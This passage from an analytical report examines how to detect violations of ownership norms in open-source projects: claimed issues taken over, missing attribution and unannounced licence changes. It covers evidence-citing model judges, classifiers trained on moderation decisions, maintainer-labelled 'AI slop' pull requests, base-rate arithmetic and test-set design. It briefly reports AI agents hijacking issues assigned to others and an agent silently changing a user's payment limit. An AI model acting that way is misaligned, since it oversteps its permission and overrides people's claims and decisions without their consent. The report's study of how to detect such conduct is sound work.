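| Missing attribution | Code that resembles a linked answer on Stack Overflow, a question site, without citing it | 80 | 59 (74%) |
| Soft forking | A full copy of a project that GitHub does not list as a copy | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Self-promotion | An outsider who links to a project of their own | 116 | 37 (32%) |
| Unannounced licence change | A new licence with neither a changelog entry nor a pull request | 18 | 16 (89%) |

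Missing attribution and soft forking concern credit for finished work. An unannounced licence change is more like the agent's change to Joan's payment limit, since in both cases someone changes a decision without telling the people who rely on it. None of Etor's categories covers a task that somebody has claimed.

Etor detected self-promotion poorly, and a detector for claims could fail for the same reason. Etor could establish from account data that an outsider had linked to their own project, but this counted as a violation only if the person had not disclosed the connection. People disclose such connections in ordinary sentences, which Etor did not interpret. They usually consent to someone taking over a bug in ordinary sentences too. Win and colleagues add that some discussions happen by email or on Slack, a workplace chat service, where the tool cannot access them.

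Win and colleagues report that an average of 74.8 percent of Etor's flags were correct across the six types. They call this the "true positive rate", a term that often means the share of real violations that a detector finds. In total, 548 of 703 flags were correct, and most of these concerned missing licences. The researchers inspected only the flagged cases, so nobody knows how many violations Etor missed.

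### Judges that must cite evidence

A language model can read the sentences that Etor could not. For a claimed issue, a judge built on such a model could work in four steps:

1. Software collects the issue, its comments and assignments, the pull request and the project's rules, as they stood when the act happened.
2. The model answers a short list of questions. Had someone else claimed the issue? Was the claim live? Was this act closed? Had anyone entitled to do so agreed to it?
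3. For each answer, the model quotes the passage it relied on, and software checks that the passage exists, that the named person wrote it, and that it came before the act.
4. The judge raises a flag only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no.

The quotation requirement works well for claims, since "I'll take this" is either in the thread or not. It works less well for missing consent, because no passage can prove that someone didn't agree. The judge can only list where it looked, so "no reply from Marek in the issue or the pull request" is a more accurate flag than "Marek never agreed."

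The judge also needs an "uncertain" option. The judge that Yang and colleagues built for RepoComplianceBench had one, and "uncertain" counted as non-compliance. That is a cautious way to score an agent in a benchmark, but a live detector that did the same would flag people for violations whenever the record had too little evidence to decide.

Evidence from online communities suggests that models have trouble with local rules. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read a comment from one of 1,989 Reddit communities and identify which of the community's rules it broke, if any. Half of the comments broke a rule, so a model that always answered "none" would score 50 percent. GPT-5.2 scored about 58 percent at best. It did fairly well on rules about civility (69 percent) and self-promotion (63 percent), but scored below 50 percent on rules about relevance,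 low effort and the need for evidence, which depend more on context. Adding the discussion, the original post and other context raised its score by only two or three points.

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and it did not have to quote evidence. Ownership may also be easier to judge in one respect, because people who claim work often leave a dated comment, whereas "low effort" is a matter of taste. But the judge would still have to know local customs, such as whether two weeks of silence ends a claim.

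### Classifiers trained on sanctions

A developer can detect violations without writing the rule down by training a classifier to distinguish acts that a community has punished from similar acts that it has not.

In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues trained language models to detect norm violations on Reddit. They searched for replies in which moderators cited a rule by number or repeated its exact text, then recovered the comments that the moderators had removed. They matched these roughly 20,000 violations with 32,000 comments from the same discussions that moderators had left alone. They trained the models on both groups, with or without the earlier conversation and the community's name.

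The best version of the classifier reached an F1 score of 78.64, about 50% higher than versions without context. Adding the community's name improved detection of every type of violation. Moderators of one gaming community, for instance, removed harassment under a civility rule because the community had no separate harassment rule, and the classifier apparently learned this. A detector of ownership claims would need similar information, since "I'll take this" claims a bug in Marek's team but not at Matplotlib.

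Park and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect moderators' biases and that some comments labelled acceptable are violations moderators missed. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) add in *Asking For It* that moderators publicly explain only some removals, so a dataset built from explanations may favour certain rules or styles of moderation. They instead used the public moderation logs of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, and paired each removal with the rules in force at the time. They still had to discard removals for which moderators gave no reason.

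Researchers may fill in the missing reasons with a model's guesses. *MoMoE* (2025), another moderation system, built its data by asking GPT-4o which rule each removed comment had broken. The instructions required GPT-4o to name the most likely rule even if it found no violation. A classifier trained on such labels learns partly from the labelling model's guesses.

Past decisions can also help models detect violations without any training. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that read text and return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each new comment, software retrieved five similar comments and the decisions on them. In six large Reddit communities, these precedents raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, from 52.7 to 65.1 percent, with all the rules available to choose from in both cases. The other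 model, Laya, did slightly worse with the precedents.

Checking new cases against a project's past decisions could suit ownership norms, because 20 old disputes about claims are too few to train a classifier but enough to look up. A detector that did this could also repeat past injustices. If maintainers used to let well-known contributors take over newcomers' issues, it would treat the practice as acceptable.

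### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Open-source maintainers have begun to penalize AI-generated contributions in large numbers, and these decisions might provide the labels that an ownership classifier needs. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", or low-value generated content. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing 173 false matches from 1,959, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

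Seven of these pull requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read them. For the rest, the researchers recorded facts such as who closed the pull request and whether it linked an issue, and then grouped the reasons that maintainers and bots had given. One author read every case, and the other two read half each. The three then agreed on a common set of categories, and a pull request could fall under several.

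| Reason given by maintainers | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| Issue hijacking | 15 | 4 |
| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| No reason given | 439 | 100 |

Issue hijacking is the category closest to the violation in Marek's team. Raskin and colleagues define it as taking an issue that a project had assigned to another contributor. However, in some of their examples people were still debating the solution, so the 15 cases may not all involve someone else's claim. A bot gave the same reason in one more case, at Nettacker, a security tool. The researchers published no measure of agreement for these categories, so it is unclear whether other readers would have found the same 15.

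Duplicates are as ambiguous here as they were among the rejected agent pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied.

The 439 silent closures would make poor training labels. A maintainer who closes a pull request without comment may be objecting to a hijacked issue, a broken test or too many submissions. Raskin and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the silence, but also mention that a project might have a policy of not replying, or that people might have explained themselves in private. More than three-quarters of the silent closures came from two projects, Transformers and Click, so a classifier could learn mainly the habits of those two groups of maintainers.

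"Looks AI to me" is a reason based on who wrote the code. A classifier trained on it would learn to recognise the style of generated text, so it might flag an agent that had asked Marek first and pass a person who took his bug without asking. Maintainers can also mistake a beginner's work for an agent's.

Agents hijacked issues in 15 of the 1,779 cases, or 0.8 percent, but the sample cannot show how often they do so in general. It includes an agent's pull request only if a maintainer used one of the search terms, so it omits work that maintainers merged without complaint or rejected under a label such as "duplicate". It may also include work by people who used no AI. Two projects supplied 42 percent of the cases, and maintainers or authors may have deleted others before the search. The researchers treat their total as a lower bound on slop in these projects.

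### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a good detector performs badly when violations are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of pull requests violate somebody's claim. The detector catches 90 percent of these violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable pull requests. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 20 are violations and the detector catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right:

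$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

All these inputs are invented, since no study has measured how often people or agents violate claims. The result depends heavily on two of them:

| Share that are violations | Sensitivity | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 99% | 5% | 29% |
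| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

Catching nearly every violation barely raises the share of alarms that are right, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent more than doubles it. The last row shows why test results can mislead. About 39 percent of the comments in Park and colleagues' dataset and half of those in PluRule were violations, so a detector looks far more reliable there than it would in daily use.

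Low violation rates are plausible for many kinds of rule. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) describes algorithms that looked for breaches of good practice in 13 collections of issues from Jira, another system for tracking work. Most of the checks that applied to every type of issue found few violations, although about half of the issues failed the check on summary length.

In the PluRule breakdown that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce, GPT-5.2 saw only the comment and named the right rule for 40.9 percent of violating comments, but wrongly flagged 30.8 percent of acceptable ones. If 2 percent of comments were violations, then out of every 1,000 comments it would name the right rule for about 8 of the 20 violations and wrongly flag about 300 acceptable comments.

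One remedy is to filter the pull requests with a simple rule before the judge reviews them. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 pull requests address an issue assigned to someone else, and that 15 of those are real violations. With its original error rates, the judge would then raise about 15 alarms, and more than 90 percent of them would be correct. However, the rule misses the other five violations, in which someone claimed the issue only in a comment. The estimate is also optimistic, because the 25 acceptable pull requests left after filtering are the ones that look most like violations.

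A detector can also be set to act only when its confidence is high, leaving the remaining cases to a person. Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 on 45 percent of the comments from the six large communities, and it was correct on 79.5 percent of those, compared with 65.1 percent overall. Laya's confidence was that high on only 2 percent of cases, and it was wrong on half of those, so developers should test whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy before relying on it.

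### Warning before an act and penalising it afterwards

With the original numbers, a detector raises 49 false alarms for every 18 correct ones. If each alarm is a warning, 49 contributors read an unnecessary sentence, but if each alarm closes a pull request, they lose work that broke no norm. Automatic closure is therefore worthwhile only if a correct closure does more than 2.7 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

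A warning is also most useful before the work starts. It might read, "Marek claimed this issue on Monday and has not released it. Has he agreed?" If Marek gave Ines the issue over lunch, she can say so, which records his consent and prevents the same false alarm later. If he did not, her agent can choose another bug.

Explaining a warning matters as much as timing it well. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021), in *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, trained a classifier that detects vandalism on Wikipedia and tells the violator which features of the edit broke the norm. A similar warning about a claim would name the claimant, the date and the comment. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on Stack Overflow, also favours a system that recognises potential violations and warns people about them, because outsiders find it hard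 to identify a community's norms.

Sometimes the detector should contact the claimant. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* recommends that bots work out why a pull request has stalled and message the person best placed to move it forward, rather than close every stalled pull request after a fixed period.

People will probably stop reading warnings if they receive three wrong ones for every right one. Penalties are also appropriate when an account ignores several clear warnings. The evidence is better by then, because Marek may have objected.

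Newcomers are likely to receive most of the wrong flags. *Check PR Issue Action* lets a project exempt trusted users, which is sensible for the maintainers but means that only other contributors can be wrongly flagged. In the slop study, maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 cases and a bot did so in 12 more. The bot's published list of common reasons includes having a new GitHub account, as many first-time contributors do.

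A low number of complaints would not prove that the flags were right. Only 4.1 percent of the contributors in the slop study protested, and Raskin and colleagues take this as partial reassurance that maintainers had not mislabelled many of them. But a newcomer who believes a project has called their work slop may leave without protesting. A project that closes pull requests automatically should at least explain how to have one reopened, and have a person read the replies.

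Win and colleagues were more careful about accusing people. They reported a violation only if two people had confirmed it and at least 80 percent of Etor's flags for that type of violation had proved correct. Even so, five of the 83 project owners who replied thought a bot had written the report.

### Building a test set

A test of these detectors needs cases in which somebody knows whether a violation took place. PluRule offers a useful design, because it pairs each violating comment with an acceptable one from the same discussion. For ownership, the pairs should differ in one part of the definition:

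| Violation | Acceptable counterpart |
|---|---|
| An agent fixes a bug that Marek claimed yesterday | It fixes a similar bug that nobody has claimed |
| The same | Marek wrote "go ahead" beforehand |
| The same | Marek had released the bug that morning |
| The same | The agent only adds a way to reproduce the fault |

A detector that flags every agent would fail all four pairs, and one that only checks for a claim would fail the last three. Some pairs should also replace the agent with a person, to test whether the detector responds to the act rather than the style of the code.

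Real cases should come from projects with different customs, including some where only a pull request counts as a claim. The builders would need to reconstruct each issue as it stood at the time of the act, so that Marek's later complaint does not reveal the answer. They would also need the rules that applied then. Samory and colleagues had such rules for Lemmy, but Kachwala and colleagues had to match old moderation decisions to the rules that Reddit listed in November 2025.

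To find violations, the builders could gather all pull requests on issues that someone else had claimed. They should not rely on sanctions, or they would miss every case in which the claimant said nothing. They could then ask the claimant, the contributor and a maintainer what happened, including anything agreed in private. If the three disagree or cannot remember, the right label is "unclear". For PluRule, three researchers agreed fully on 85 of 100 sampled cases, but they only had to decide which rule a moderator had cited. Deciding whether a claim was still active would probably cause more disagreement.

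The builders would do better with two samples than one. A random sample of pull requests would show how common violations are, but if the rate were 2 percent, the builders would have to examine about 10,000 to find 200. A second sample, enriched with violations, would let them measure sensitivity and false alarms while examining fewer pull requests. Together, the two samples would give the share of alarms that are right in ordinary use. The builders also need many acceptable cases, because a detector that raised no false alarms on 300 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, with 2 percent violations, roughly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

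Team chats and shared documents would be harder to cover, because their logs are private and people seldom write down who owns a paragraph or a question. Members of a few teams could keep diaries for a month, noting each time a colleague or a colleague's agent did something that was the diary keeper's to do. The diaries would also include violations that people noticed but were too polite to mention.
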